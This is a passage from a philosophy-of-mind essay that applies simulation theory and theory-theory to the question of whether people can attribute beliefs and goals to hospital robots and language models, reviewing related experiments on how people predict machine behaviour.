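Saxe thinks this reply fails when errors follow a pattern. She compares such errors to mistakes about a water slide that ends in a spiral. Many people expect a rubber ring to keep curving after it leaves the slide, and hardly anyone expects it to curve the other way. An observer using a scale model would make mistakes in both directions, so mistakes in only one direction indicate a false theory. She finds the same pattern in psychology. People expect others to reason more logically than they actually do, which is why Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience still shock students.

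But a faulty model can also err consistently in one direction. If the model slide is rougher than the real one, the toy ring will fall short every time. People who imagine themselves in Milgram's laboratory leave out the experimenter's pressure to obey, so they will always predict too little obedience. One-sided errors alone therefore don't refute the simulationist, who has to check in each case whether some missing input would produce that particular mistake.

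Some of Saxe's cases are hard to explain by simulation. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often each was responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they expected their spouse to answer. People tended to take credit and blame equally, but expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. If they had simulated their spouse using their own habits of judgement, they would have predicted an even-handed answer. They seem much more likely to have applied a general belief that others are self-serving.

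Saxe's other main example comes from Ted Ruffman's work with four-year-olds. A child and an adult see a dish of red and green beads and another dish of yellow ones. The experimenter moves a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say "red", and none say "yellow". A child who simulated the adult properly would say that the adult doesn't know, while one who failed to adjust for the adult's ignorance would say "green". Saxe infers that the children follow a rule that people who are ignorant of something get it wrong.

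A simulationist could suggest that the child tries to disconnect what she knows, as Gordon's observers do, but clumsily removes green altogether, which leaves red. This would explain the mistake, but the only evidence for it is the mistake itself. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers new replies to several such cases in adults and children, and argues that simulation theory can account for them.

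Nichols and Stich partly withdrew their argument in 2003. They noticed that people are good at predicting what others will infer and bad at predicting biased choices, and proposed that accurate predictions generally come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe objects that a theory can also be accurate most of the time. The curse of knowledge is another problem for their proposal, because its errors seem to come from simulation.

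Saxe's own conclusion leaves room for simulation. A person's beliefs about how minds work might guide her choice of inputs to a simulation and correct its results. This mixture explains all the errors, but it gives up the claim that we understand others without using any psychological knowledge. That seriously weakens Gordon's position but does little damage to Goldman's, since he had already let theory help with the inputs. The mixture doesn't explain what mastery of a mental concept consists in, because a person who had never heard that people are self-serving could still understand perfectly well what a belief is.

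Ruffman's rule, that ignorant people get things wrong, bears more directly on the concept. A child who follows it will predict that Maxi, who missed the move, will go to the wrong place. When there are only two places, the wrong one is the box, so she passes the false-belief task without attributing to him the belief that the chocolate is there. William Fabricius and colleagues argued in 2010 that many four- and five-year-olds pass in this way, noting that they often give wrong answers about people whose beliefs are true. Adding a third hiding place would help separate these children from those who understand what Maxi believes, because the rule doesn't predict which wrong place he will choose.

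## What each view implies for attributing beliefs and goals to machines

A hospital's delivery robot recharges at a dock beside the lift. One night, while the robot's sensors are off, a caretaker moves the dock to the loading bay. In the morning the battery runs low and the robot sets off for the lift. Anna, who saw the caretaker move the dock, says, "It believes the dock is by the lift."

This is Maxi's story with a machine in his place. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, uses a simpler case. A robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on, and the cleaner turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station is. Someone who expects it to go there, and remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, will move the bin. Total projection would be enough to predict this cleaner, because the station stays where it is, but it would give the wrong answer in Anna's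 case.

Two robots that work differently might set off for the lift in the same way. One plans its routes from a map that shows the dock beside the lift. The other has no map. When its battery runs low, it follows a route that an engineer programmed at installation, forty metres ahead and then left.

A language model can make the same sort of mistake in words. Suppose a town's library moved from Mill Street to Station Road after developers collected a model's training text. Anna asks the model where the library is, and it answers "Mill Street".

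### Whether the state plays the right role

According to theory-theorists, Anna reasons from principles. The robot detected the dock next to the lift yesterday, and its sensors were off when the dock moved, so it still has the old location. It needs to recharge, so it will go to the lift. A child predicts what Maxi will do by the same steps, but uses a principle about seeing where Anna uses one about sensors.

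The account also explains what would make "It believes the dock is by the lift" true. On Lewis's method, belief is whatever plays a certain role, and nothing in the definition requires neurons. The robot has the belief if it has a state that its sensors produced, that guides its movements in combination with its goals, and that changes when the sensors detect something new. Anna can test for such a state:

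- If she blocks the corridor, the robot with the map reaches the same spot by another way.
- If she gives it a parcel for an engineer who is working at the dock, it uses the same map entry for a different purpose.
- If she sends it past the loading bay, it corrects the map.

The robot with the fixed route fails all three tests, so a theory-theorist can credit the first robot with something like a belief and deny it to the second. Anna would have predicted both robots' behavior correctly that morning, which is why one successful prediction is weak evidence that the theory's terms apply.

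Even the first robot's states play only part of the role of belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of deciding how much of the role is enough the specificity problem. People typically feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, the robot has no beliefs. On an account as coarse as Dennett's, even a chess computer might have them. Davies notes that functionalists don't require a state to play exactly the role described in our present, presumably flawed, folk theory. The theory-theorist can therefore accept a state that plays only part of the role, but she still has to say which missing parts matter.

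Anna could also use a theory that doesn't mention beliefs. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine a man who asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and hears Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might say that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan, or that one of its modules turned the sound of his request into the wrong text. Larghi and Datteri suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that people without training in cognitive science sometimes explain machines in the second way. Anna could likewise say that the robot's map is out of date, and she would predict its route just as well. So predicting a machine successfully from stored information doesn't show that the information is about beliefs.

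### Goals without desires

Anna also thinks that the robot wants to recharge. Datteri points out that someone can credit a machine with beliefs and desires without expecting it to act rationally on them. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still doubt that it will act sensibly. Without some principle that connects desires with action, Anna cannot predict what the robot will do from her premises about it.

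One can also expect rational behaviour without attributing desires. Datteri describes the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", published in 1991, in which the analyst specifies a system's goal, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computing power, and then works out what behaviour would best serve the goal. An analyst can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature within a range without saying that the thermostat desires this.

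The robot's goal is just as easy to state when the dock has moved, but the second step is harder than it looks. If Anna models the hospital as it is, the robot's best action is to drive to the loading bay. Anderson requires her to include only what is accessible to the system, so her model has to keep the dock where the robot last detected it. This is very close to what Apperly and Butterfill call registration. Datteri doesn't say so, but it seems to follow that an observer can attribute a goal to a machine without considering its information only as long as that information is correct.

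The language model's goal is unclear. Anderson recognised that any behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal, so the analyst needs outside constraints to choose one. The answer "Mill Street" would serve the goal of telling the truth from old information, but it would equally serve the goal of repeating the address that appeared most often in the training text. To test this, Anna could paste in a notice about the move and ask again. The answer should change if the model aims at the truth, but not if it aims to repeat the most common address. The result would rule out one goal without showing that the model desires the other.

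### How similar the machine has to be

On Goldman's view, a simulator imagines needing to recharge and believing that the dock is by the lift, and finds herself deciding to go there. She then classifies the imagined belief and attributes it to the robot. Under Goldman's two conditions, she can trust the result if her starting states and reasoning are enough like the robot's. He stated these conditions for people, so applying them to a robot extends his view.

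Two systems can be similar at more than one level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a cognitive process, which we can describe by what it computes and how, from the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, a brain and a computer can both work out the grammar of a sentence. A robot without neurons could therefore meet Goldman's condition if it plans routes in roughly the way Anna does.

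The encyclopedia's definition of simulation, however, requires reuse of the same type of mechanism. Anna's brain and the robot's processor are of different types, so even a perfect match would not count as simulating the robot. Heal objected in 1994 to building such a requirement into simulation theory. She argued that if someone had one mechanism for real decisions and another that followed the same logical principles for imagined ones, it shouldn't matter that there were two. The encyclopedia replies that intuitions about such a case are unclear and that the definition has to be useful to science. This dispute hardly matters for Anna, because she wants to know whether she can rely on the result, and that depends on the process.

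Anna can rely on the simulation while the robot is setting off, because almost any planner would head for the place where it has the dock recorded. The simulation becomes unreliable when the robot reaches that place and there is only a bare wall. Anna would look around, ask a porter, and perhaps remember the scraping noise in the night, whereas the robot might reverse and try again until its battery is flat. The common sense that helps her notice exceptions when she simulates a friend misleads her here, and she can't tell from the simulation where the similarity ends.

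In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that consulting one's own brain works for predicting other people but misleads us about systems with a different design, and that people do it without noticing. Grzankowski and colleagues report a related worry that projecting human traits onto language models may lead people to trust the models too much or misjudge their moral status.

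Language models also differ from Anna in ways that are hard to guess from their fluency. In 2024, models had difficulty counting the letters "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They consider this closer to a limit of perception than a failure of thought. Anna can see the letters, so when she simulates the model, she expects it to count them. Her simulation doesn't meet Goldman's condition about starting states, because the model lacks her access to the letters.

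The concept she applies raises a further problem. Suppose "belief" stands for the kind of state that triggers her introspective mechanism. If that kind is neural, the robot's map entry is not a belief, however closely it resembles one, just as fool's gold is not gold. If the kind is wider, and the neural properties merely indicate it in human beings, the robot could have beliefs. But the theorist would then have to say what the wider kind is, and the obvious answer is the role the state plays. Goldman can thus either exclude the robot because of what it is made of or borrow that answer from theory-theory. On his 1993 account, the robot would also have to feel something, which is a demanding requirement for a belief about a dock.

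### Explaining the robot by facts

An observer who simulates in the way Gordon describes can predict the robot's behaviour without the concept of belief. If the dock were still by the lift, she would say that the robot is going there because the dock is there. Since the dock has moved, she disconnects that fact and adds the "as if" fact that the dock is by the lift, as with the moved treasure. Gordon does not discuss machines, but each of these steps applies to the robot. If Anna then says "It believes the dock is by the lift", she is putting herself in the robot's place and asserting that the dock is there.

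The same steps work on things that nobody thinks have beliefs. A guidebook printed before the library moved gives the library's address as Mill Street. Anna can disconnect the move, add an "as if" fact and predict exactly what is on the page. People can project themselves even into Dennett's bridge, so projecting themselves easily into a robot or a language model is no evidence that it has a mind. On Gordon's account, Anna does the same thing with the guidebook as when she seriously ascribes a belief. He could say that she is only being fanciful about the guidebook, but he cannot appeal to truth conditions to distinguish the two cases, because he gives belief ascriptions none.

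Gordon's argument from economy also weakens as the observer and the target become less alike, because using oneself as a stand-in saves effort only when few corrections are needed. Anna and a porter in the same corridor both notice the wet floor, the crying child and the smell of smoke, but the robot may detect none of these except as obstacles. To simulate the robot, Anna would have to set aside almost everything she knows. It would be easier to use a short list of what the robot does detect, which is a small theory of the robot. Gordon makes a similar concession about people from very different cultures, and by his own reasoning, theory should often work better than simulation for machines.

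Applied to machines, Gordon's account of emotion leads to a characteristic mistake. Gordon says that when someone looks frightened and we cannot tell why, we use our own emotional responses to search the surroundings for something frightening. If the robot stops dead in the corridor, Anna may search for a hazard, although it stopped because sunlight had blinded a sensor. She might do better to take the robot's role, as a diner might take the waiter's, which Gordon calls a change of position. Anyone who knows what couriers do can predict most of the robot's day.

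### Following what the states are about

On Heal's view, Anna can simulate the robot as far as its states are connected by their content. Suppose the map shows the dock by the lift, the lift at the end of the east corridor, and the east corridor closed for cleaning. Anna can think about the corridors and work out that the robot will go round by the west one, just as she worked out Tom's plans by thinking about museums. She can't work out in this way that cold weather will drain the battery, just as she can't work out a drug's effects by imagining them. Heal's argument is about people, but it doesn't seem to depend on what the thinker is made of.

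The robot with the fixed route has no such connections to follow. If someone starts it ten metres further along the corridor, it still goes forty metres, turns, and hits a wall.

Anna's beliefs about the dock connect with what she knows about electricity, caretakers and theft. The map robot's entry for the dock connects only with its routes and its battery, so it is hard to say exactly what the robot believes. Its behaviour fits "The dock is by the lift", but it also fits "Standing at that spot ends the low-battery signal". Heal's method works without settling which of these the robot believes, as long as Anna asks only about routes.

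A language model has far more connections. If it gives Mill Street as the library's address, it will probably also recommend a café and a bus stop near Mill Street, and Anna can predict these answers by thinking about the town. Among simulation accounts, Heal's therefore offers the best prospects for simulating a language model. But some of a model's answers follow a familiar pattern of words rather than the content of the question. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is to operate on the boy says "That boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave that answer even in versions where the boy's mother had died instead.

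People make similar slips. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues use this to argue that such failures don't show that models cannot reason. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone simulating a model. Anna will make the mistake about Moses herself but probably not the one about the surgeon, so her simulations will be wrong where the model's slips differ from hers.

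### Two definitions and a guidebook

Peacocke's clause and Davies's simulation variant both describe what Anna commits herself to when she attributes a belief. Davies compared them for people. They give different results for machines:

| | Peacocke: the target is in a state with the same functional role as Anna's own belief would have | Davies's variant: Anna would judge the same thing if she simulated the target |
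|---|---|---|
| Robot with a map | Met only if a partial match counts as "the same" | Met |
| Robot with a fixed route | Not met | Met |
| Language model that answers "Mill Street" | Depends on how its answers hang together and what produces them | Met |
| Old guidebook | Not met | Met, if Anna is willing to imagine being a guidebook |

If Anna believed that the dock was by the lift, the bare wall would surprise her, and she would direct a lost engineer to the lift. The map entry has neither effect, so her attribution is false if we read Peacocke's clause strictly. On a looser reading, the attribution is true if the map entry matches that belief in the respects that matter, but we still need to specify which respects those are.

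Davies's variant has the opposite fault, because it allows Anna to attribute beliefs to things that have none. It also allowed a false attribution when she simulated Tom, but he at least had beliefs about museums. Appealing to ideal simulation would not fix this, because we would first have to decide whether an ideal simulation of the fixed-route robot would contain any belief. When we apply the variant to people, we can assume that they have minds to simulate, but whether a machine has one is often what Anna is trying to find out.

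### Arguments against belief in language models

Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationists" for people who reject every attribution of mental states to language models and "inflationists" for people who accept some. They examine two kinds of deflationist argument and find neither conclusive.

The first argument is that a model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at some of them, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an isolated failure may have another cause, as when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", and that people also fail at things they are able to do.

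This reply is more convincing for abilities such as arithmetic than for beliefs, because most of what a belief does is guide a range of answers and actions. Suppose the model gives the library's address as Mill Street but directs Anna to a bus for Station Road, and its answers keep changing with the wording of her question. One could still say that the model has a belief and some other factor keeps it from showing, but if the answers vary widely enough, the belief would explain little.

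The other deflationist argument appeals to how the model produces its answers. In one version, we don't need beliefs to explain the answers because the model is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Explaining Anna's behaviour by her neurons doesn't normally rule out explaining it by her beliefs. They add that "it predicts the next word" would fit any answer, so it gives us no reason to expect "Mill Street" rather than something else.

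The outdated answer is a harder case than theirs, because here the model's history does yield predictions. Anyone who knows when the training text ends can expect the model to be wrong about whatever has changed since. But the model's history and a false belief can both explain the error. Maxi is wrong about the chocolate because he was away when it was moved, and nobody concludes from this that he has no belief about it. So the argument that beliefs are superfluous still fails here.

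In another version, the model's history makes understanding impossible. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot rest on any intention to communicate, partly because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent such things during training, and that nobody has established which histories a mental state requires. The model has only other people's reports of the library, whereas the robot's sensors once detected the dock. That difference cannot by itself rule out belief, because Anna believes many things about towns she has only read about.

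### How little a belief can be

After answering these arguments, Grzankowski and colleagues propose a "modest inflationism". They argue that people's readiness to describe language models as believing and wanting things is evidence about what our concepts cover, though other findings could overturn it. Similarly, they say, ordinary use of the word "plant" helps to show which natural kind it picks out, even though science may correct that usage by excluding kelp.

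Simulation theory gives a reason to treat this evidence with caution. If people attribute beliefs by putting themselves in the other's place, they will attribute them wherever this is easy to do, and fluent text makes it very easy. Grzankowski and colleagues mention ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that could fool people briefly. They could reply that how people use the word "belief" bears on what it means, not on whether a particular machine has beliefs. That is fair, but it means that Anna's readiness to say that the model believes something is only weak evidence that it does until she knows more about the model.

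They also raise an objection to their own reliance on undemanding accounts of belief such as Jerry Fodor's, on which a belief that p is an internal state with the content p and the right causal powers. If Fodor's account is false, a model that satisfies it may have no beliefs. If we simply agree to use "belief" in his sense, it is trivial that any model satisfying the account has beliefs. They answer that even if Fodor left out much of what human belief involves, his criteria pick out a real but simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief.

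The robot with the map plausibly has an F-belief about the dock. The robot with the fixed route doesn't, and neither does the guidebook, whose words have content but don't guide any behaviour of its own. Whether the language model has an F-belief about the library depends on whether an internal state with the content that the library is in Mill Street produces its various answers. So F-belief draws the distinctions that Davies's variant missed. The weak point is the claim that F-belief is a real kind. Grzankowski and colleagues say that Fodor's criteria are not arbitrary, but their case would be stronger if states that met the criteria were found to share other important features.

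F-belief also has to satisfy Strawson's requirement, which they do not discuss. If "believes" meant one thing for Anna and something thinner for the robot, Anna would be using two concepts. She can avoid this by using the thinner sense for both, so that her belief about the dock is also an F-belief, with surprise, doubt and conversation added. "The robot and I believe different things about the dock" would then be true in a single sense of "believe", provided that she doesn't expect the robot to be surprised.

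### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a machine, like Tom, has beliefs if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour. Datteri presents Dennett's version as instrumentalist, meaning that the observer treats the robot as if it had beliefs in order to predict what it will do. The blogger pauldfr, in *What does it mean to have a mind?*, calls these "as-if" states and distinguishes them from conscious states and from functional states, which are identifiable states inside the system that carry information and help explain its behaviour. Saying that a car "doesn't want to" start attributes only an as-if state to it.

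The same essay describes research by Anthropic, which found internal representations of stress in its model Claude when the model discovered that it had limited resources for a task. Anthropic calls such states "functional emotions" and does not take them to show consciousness. In pauldfr's view, models are clearly developing something like functional states, but the ones found so far are not very informative, because a model that has learned the concept of stress can be expected to produce more stressed behaviour when that concept becomes active. Similarly, a researcher who found an internal state representing the library as being in Mill Street would still have to show that the model relies on that state for its own answers, and doesn't just use it to represent what someone might say.

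A co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman objects, in a comment on pauldfr's essay, that states can be real without being identifiable parts of the machinery. According to the two philosophers' view, which they call "objective interpretationism", beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological evidence. The view doesn't require a person or machine to have structured internal representations in order to have beliefs.

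On this view, the guidebook has no beliefs because it has no behaviour to explain. For one morning, the robot with the fixed route behaves as if it had a belief, but the route alone best explains everything it does, including what it does when someone blocks the corridor. Many functionalists would still want to examine a machine's internal organisation, because they hold that two machines could behave alike in every situation while only one had the organisation that belief requires.

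Lederman and his co-author also disagree with pauldfr about what the believer is. They suggest that each conversation with a model is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Suppose Anna pastes in the notice about the library, and the model gives the address as Station Road for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation, it answers "Mill Street" again. A single believer would have changed its mind and then changed it back for no reason, whereas two believers would each be consistent, and the second would never have seen the notice. This problem doesn't arise for the robot with the map, because once it has corrected the entry for the dock, it will go to the loading bay the next morning as well.

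## How people attribute beliefs and goals to robots and chatbots

When Anna says that the robot believes the dock is by the lift, she may have simulated the robot or applied a theory of what such machines do. She may also just be using a convenient phrase, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. Researchers have measured people's arm movements, brain activity, glances and predictions as they deal with machines. Few of these experiments were designed to distinguish between the three explanations, but several provide relevant evidence.

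### Moving while a robot moves

If people use their own motor system to follow what others do, watching one movement should interfere with making a different one. James Kilner and colleagues tested this in 2003 by having participants swing an arm from side to side while watching someone else swing an arm up and down. The participants' own swings strayed up and down. According to *How instructions modify perception*, Kilner's team suggested that watching and moving both activate the brain's premotor areas, so the arm's path becomes a blend of the two movements.

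A robot arm interfered less with people's movements than a human did. The review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* reports no interference from the arm, while *Atypical interference effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions* reports only that interference was greater with a human. In later experiments, a humanoid robot did interfere, though less than a person did. When Chaminade and Cheng hid the humanoid's body under a cloth, the interference disappeared. How an agent moves also seems to matter. Human arms speed up and slow down in a characteristic way, and Kilner's group found more interference from such movements than from movements at constant speed, although another group reported a counter-example. Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012), in *Moving Just Like You*, also tie the effect to how similarly the agent and the observer move.

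This fits Goldman's condition that a simulator should resemble her target. But an arm swinging up and down has no obvious goal, and nobody had to attribute one to it. People can also understand the goals of a machine that doesn't much resemble them. Anyone who watches an industrial arm lower a door onto a car can see where the door is going. So interference may accompany understanding a goal without being necessary for it. The effect of the cloth is also hard to explain in purely motor terms, since the cloth presumably changed what people took the moving thing to be, not how it moved.

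### Playing against a robot

People's beliefs about what an agent is also affect their brain activity. Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, scanned 20 men who played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against four opponents: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a humanoid robot that looked like a five-year-old child, and a man. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 20 points each, and if both defected, they earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 points and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore never earned a player more points than cooperating. But the experimenters had told the men to beat their opponents, which gave them a reason to defect and to think about what their opponents would do.

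All four opponents played at random, though none of the men realised this. Activity in two brain regions, the medial frontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, rose steadily from the computer to the Lego arms, the humanoid and the man. Both regions are usually active when people think about other minds. The men also found the more human-like opponents more intelligent and more fun. Yet they defected in about 60 per cent of rounds and decided at about the same speed whoever the opponent was.

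Krach and colleagues interpret the activity in two ways. They write that the more human an opponent seems, the more people model its mind, which sounds like theory theory. They also suggest that people find it easier to put themselves in a human-like opponent's place and consider what they would do, which is simulation. The scans fit both interpretations. They also fit another explanation, that the men paid more attention to opponents they enjoyed playing, since the extra activity made no difference to how they played.

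*The role of social cognition in decision making* describes earlier experiments in which medial prefrontal activity was higher when participants thought they were playing a person, even if the "person" and the "computer" made identical moves. The review *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* draws the same conclusion about robots, explaining the difference by what people believe about the opponent rather than what the opponent does. Theory-theorists can cite this as evidence that people consult general knowledge about machines. But Goldman lets theory help to set up a simulation, so he could say that this knowledge determines whether people try to simulate at all. In one of the experiments, participants had heard that the computer chose at random, so they had a good reason to stop thinking about its next move.

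Researchers can also test whether people put themselves in a robot's place by checking whether they adopt its viewpoint. In *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective*, participants judged whether digits were normal or mirror-reversed. Some digits were upright only from the position of one of two watching robots. The researchers expected faster or more accurate answers when a digit faced the robot that participants had interacted with beforehand. They instead found a larger gap between response times for normal and mirrored digits, which only partly supports their hypothesis. This task comes closer than a brain scan to Gordon's egocentric shift, but a person can work out how a digit looks from across the table without attributing a belief to anyone.

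### Predicting what a robot has seen

*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) recommends false-belief tasks for studying how people predict robots' behavior, because people who assume the robot shares all their beliefs will predict wrongly in these tasks. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four such experiments with 155 people. Participants watched videos in which a humanoid robot sees someone put a ball in one of two baskets. The experimenter pulls a curtain in front of the robot, moves the ball to the other basket and asks the robot where the ball is. An eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot pointed.

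When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked ahead expected the robot to point to the old basket. They knew the ball had moved, so they were not using total projection. But they could have either imagined sitting behind the curtain or reasoned that a camera needs a clear view.

When the curtain was transparent, four people expected the old basket and six the new one. Someone who imagined herself in the robot's place, with her own eyesight, would have imagined seeing the ball move, so she should have expected the new basket. The nearly even split suggests that people doubted whether the robot sees as they do, which is a doubt based on knowledge about robots. However, the sample was very small. Even if four in five people expected the new basket, a sample of ten would include six or fewer who did about one time in eight.

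In the second experiment, the baskets made distinctive noises behind an opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight people who looked ahead assumed the robot could hear where the ball went. But they report that these people looked at the arm that, under their coding, would indicate the opposite assumption, so this result deserves little weight.

The third experiment gave people a chance to learn from the robot's behaviour. Some saw it point correctly despite the opaque curtain, and others saw it point incorrectly despite the transparent one. Accuracy rose from 26 per cent for the first prediction to 64 per cent for the second and about 70 per cent after that. A simulator could improve by changing what she imagines the robot can see, and a theorist could improve by revising a principle. People might also have learned a rule about pointing, such as "it always points to where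 the ball is", without thinking about the robot's mind.

In the last experiment, Thellman and Ziemke told half the participants what the robot could and couldn't perceive. These participants predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The information clearly helped only when participants were told that the robot could see through the opaque curtain. This was also the only case in which the robot would point to where the ball really was, so anyone who believed the statement could ignore the robot's view and follow the ball. People's first guess was also most likely to be wrong in this case, which left more room for improvement. Still, people who reason from a theory of the robot should be able to add a fact about its sensors in the other cases too. The experiment is weak evidence that they find this hard, but it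 was too small to establish it.

### Saying it and believing it

One of Krach's participants complained that the humanoid "always knows what I am playing", although it was pressing buttons at random. It is unclear whether he meant it. Thellman and Ziemke think researchers can set such questions aside. They distinguish between what mental states people attribute to robots and whether people think robots have minds. They point out that when we see Donald Duck angrily chasing chipmunks, we attribute his behaviour to mental states while knowing he has none.

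In surveys, people's willingness to attribute mental states to robots depends heavily on the question. Gray, Gray and Wegner found in 2007 that people credited robots with memory and planning but not with fear or pain. Sytsma and Machery found a different division in 2010, with people willing to say that a robot saw red but not that it felt anger or pain. In a 2014 study by Fiala and colleagues, people given the choice preferred to say that a robot "identified" the location of a box than to use the mental word "knew". People may also describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when asked directly.

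Datteri objects to Thellman and Ziemke's separation. On his analysis, to attribute a belief to a robot is to believe that the robot has it, so nobody can attribute a belief without being committed to its existence. People can, however, *say* that a robot believes something without believing that it does. He calls people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real their "folk-ontological stance", and he distinguishes several stances that people using the same words could hold.

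| Stance | What Anna thinks when she says "It believes the dock is by the lift" |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot has this belief |
| Eliminativism | It does not have this belief |
| Reductionism | Something non-mental makes the remark reasonable, such as an entry in the robot's map |
| Fictionalism | The robot has this belief in a story or game |
| Agnosticism | She has no opinion about whether it has the belief |

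Anna might also treat the robot as if it had beliefs, as an instrumentalist does. Datteri leaves this off the list because it is a decision rather than a belief, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument without thinking it true.

His conclusion depends on his definition of attribution, which Gordon would not accept. If simulating someone can represent his state of mind without any judgement, a person could represent Donald Duck as angry while having no beliefs about a duck's mental states. But under either definition, a fictionalist, who describes a machine without commitment, still has to work out what the robot in her story does next. She can use the same two methods as a realist, imagining being the robot or applying principles about it. Evidence that people simulate robots would therefore not show that they take the robots' beliefs to be real, and evidence that they don't take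 those beliefs to be real would not show that they use a theory.

The experiments with eye-trackers and scanners did not test for these stances, and neither do tasks for children. In *Theory of Robot Mind*, a robot takes Maxi's place in the false-belief task, and a ball replaces the chocolate. A child who correctly predicts where the robot will look may think that it has a belief, or she may just be following a story.

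### Starting from oneself

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation of why people treat non-human things as human. As Krach and colleagues summarise it, we base our judgements of unfamiliar agents on what we know about ourselves and other people, because we learn this earlier and in more detail than anything else. We do so more readily when the agent resembles us, as a robot with a face does, or a hummingbird in a film slowed down to human speed. The tendency is also stronger when we want to make sense of what an agent does or when we want company.

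On this hypothesis, people then correct for the differences they know about. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) speculated that something similar happens with robots, and called it "anthropocentric anchoring and adjustment". This would explain why people in their later experiments first assumed that an opaque curtain blocks a robot's view, then changed their minds after watching the robot.

Chatbots lack faces, but they use language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists natural language among the resemblances that lead people to ascribe human qualities to AI systems. It also lists the words we use to describe these systems, which are a different kind of cause. Someone might say that a model "thinks" because everyone around her says so, without using her own mind as a starting point.

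The hypothesis leaves open whether people simulate, because it covers both knowledge of oneself and knowledge of human beings in general, and using the second sounds more like applying a theory. The two can be distinguished by comparing different people's predictions about a machine. People who start from what humans in general do should all make roughly the same predictions, while people who start from themselves should predict differently if they would act differently.

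### Predicting what a chatbot will choose

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when acting for a busy user. They earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

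He and colleagues describe the predictions with a formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (model's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how much people base their predictions on what they would do themselves, and r measures how much they adjust for the difference between the model and people in general. Someone who knew exactly what the model would do would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. In the example, the average person gave away 27 tokens and GPT-4o gave away 49. The estimates for this choice were about 0.35 for ρ and 0.20 for r. By the formula, a person who would give away 50 tokens predicts that the model will give away about 40, and one who would give away none predicts about 22.

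Across the nine problems, people started partly from themselves and partly from people in general (ρ between 0.15 and 0.49), and they corrected for at most a fifth of the real difference (r between 0.08 and 0.20). Those with more experience of such systems did no better.

To check whether people were simply repeating their own earlier answers, He and colleagues included a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves, about giving away some of 200 tokens. Generous people again expected the chatbot to be generous, whereas their willingness to gamble was only weakly related to this prediction. In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of a chatbot's and relied on their own choices to a similar extent. On average, the estimate of ρ was 0.87 times as large for the chatbot as for people.

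These errors are egocentric, like the ones adults make about one another, and simulation explains them just as easily. But participants could also make them without projecting anything. They knew that the chatbot had instructions to act for a user, and someone who thinks giving half is right would give half herself and expect a good assistant to do the same. Her view about what is right would explain both answers, and it would produce similar results for predictions about people if she expects most people to do what is right.

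### Predicting what a chatbot will get wrong

There is less evidence about what people expect a model to know. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. Their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, relying on people's confidence led to the worst results with the largest models, because a few good answers made people expect too much.

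He and colleagues also report that people who see how a human did on one task can predict well how that person will do on another, but they predict poorly when the agent is a language model. They cite a 2024 finding by Dreyfuss and Raux that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for models too.

These errors are human-centred but not necessarily egocentric. A person who thinks that anyone who can do college physics can do simple sums may be applying a general principle about people or thinking of herself. To find out, researchers would have to record what each participant knows. If people who know, as Anna does, that the library moved to Station Road are more likely than others to expect the model to answer "Station Road", they are crediting it with their own knowledge, as adults did with the girl whose violin had moved. Vafa and colleagues asked people about the model's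 answers but did not ask for their own, so their survey cannot show whether this happens.

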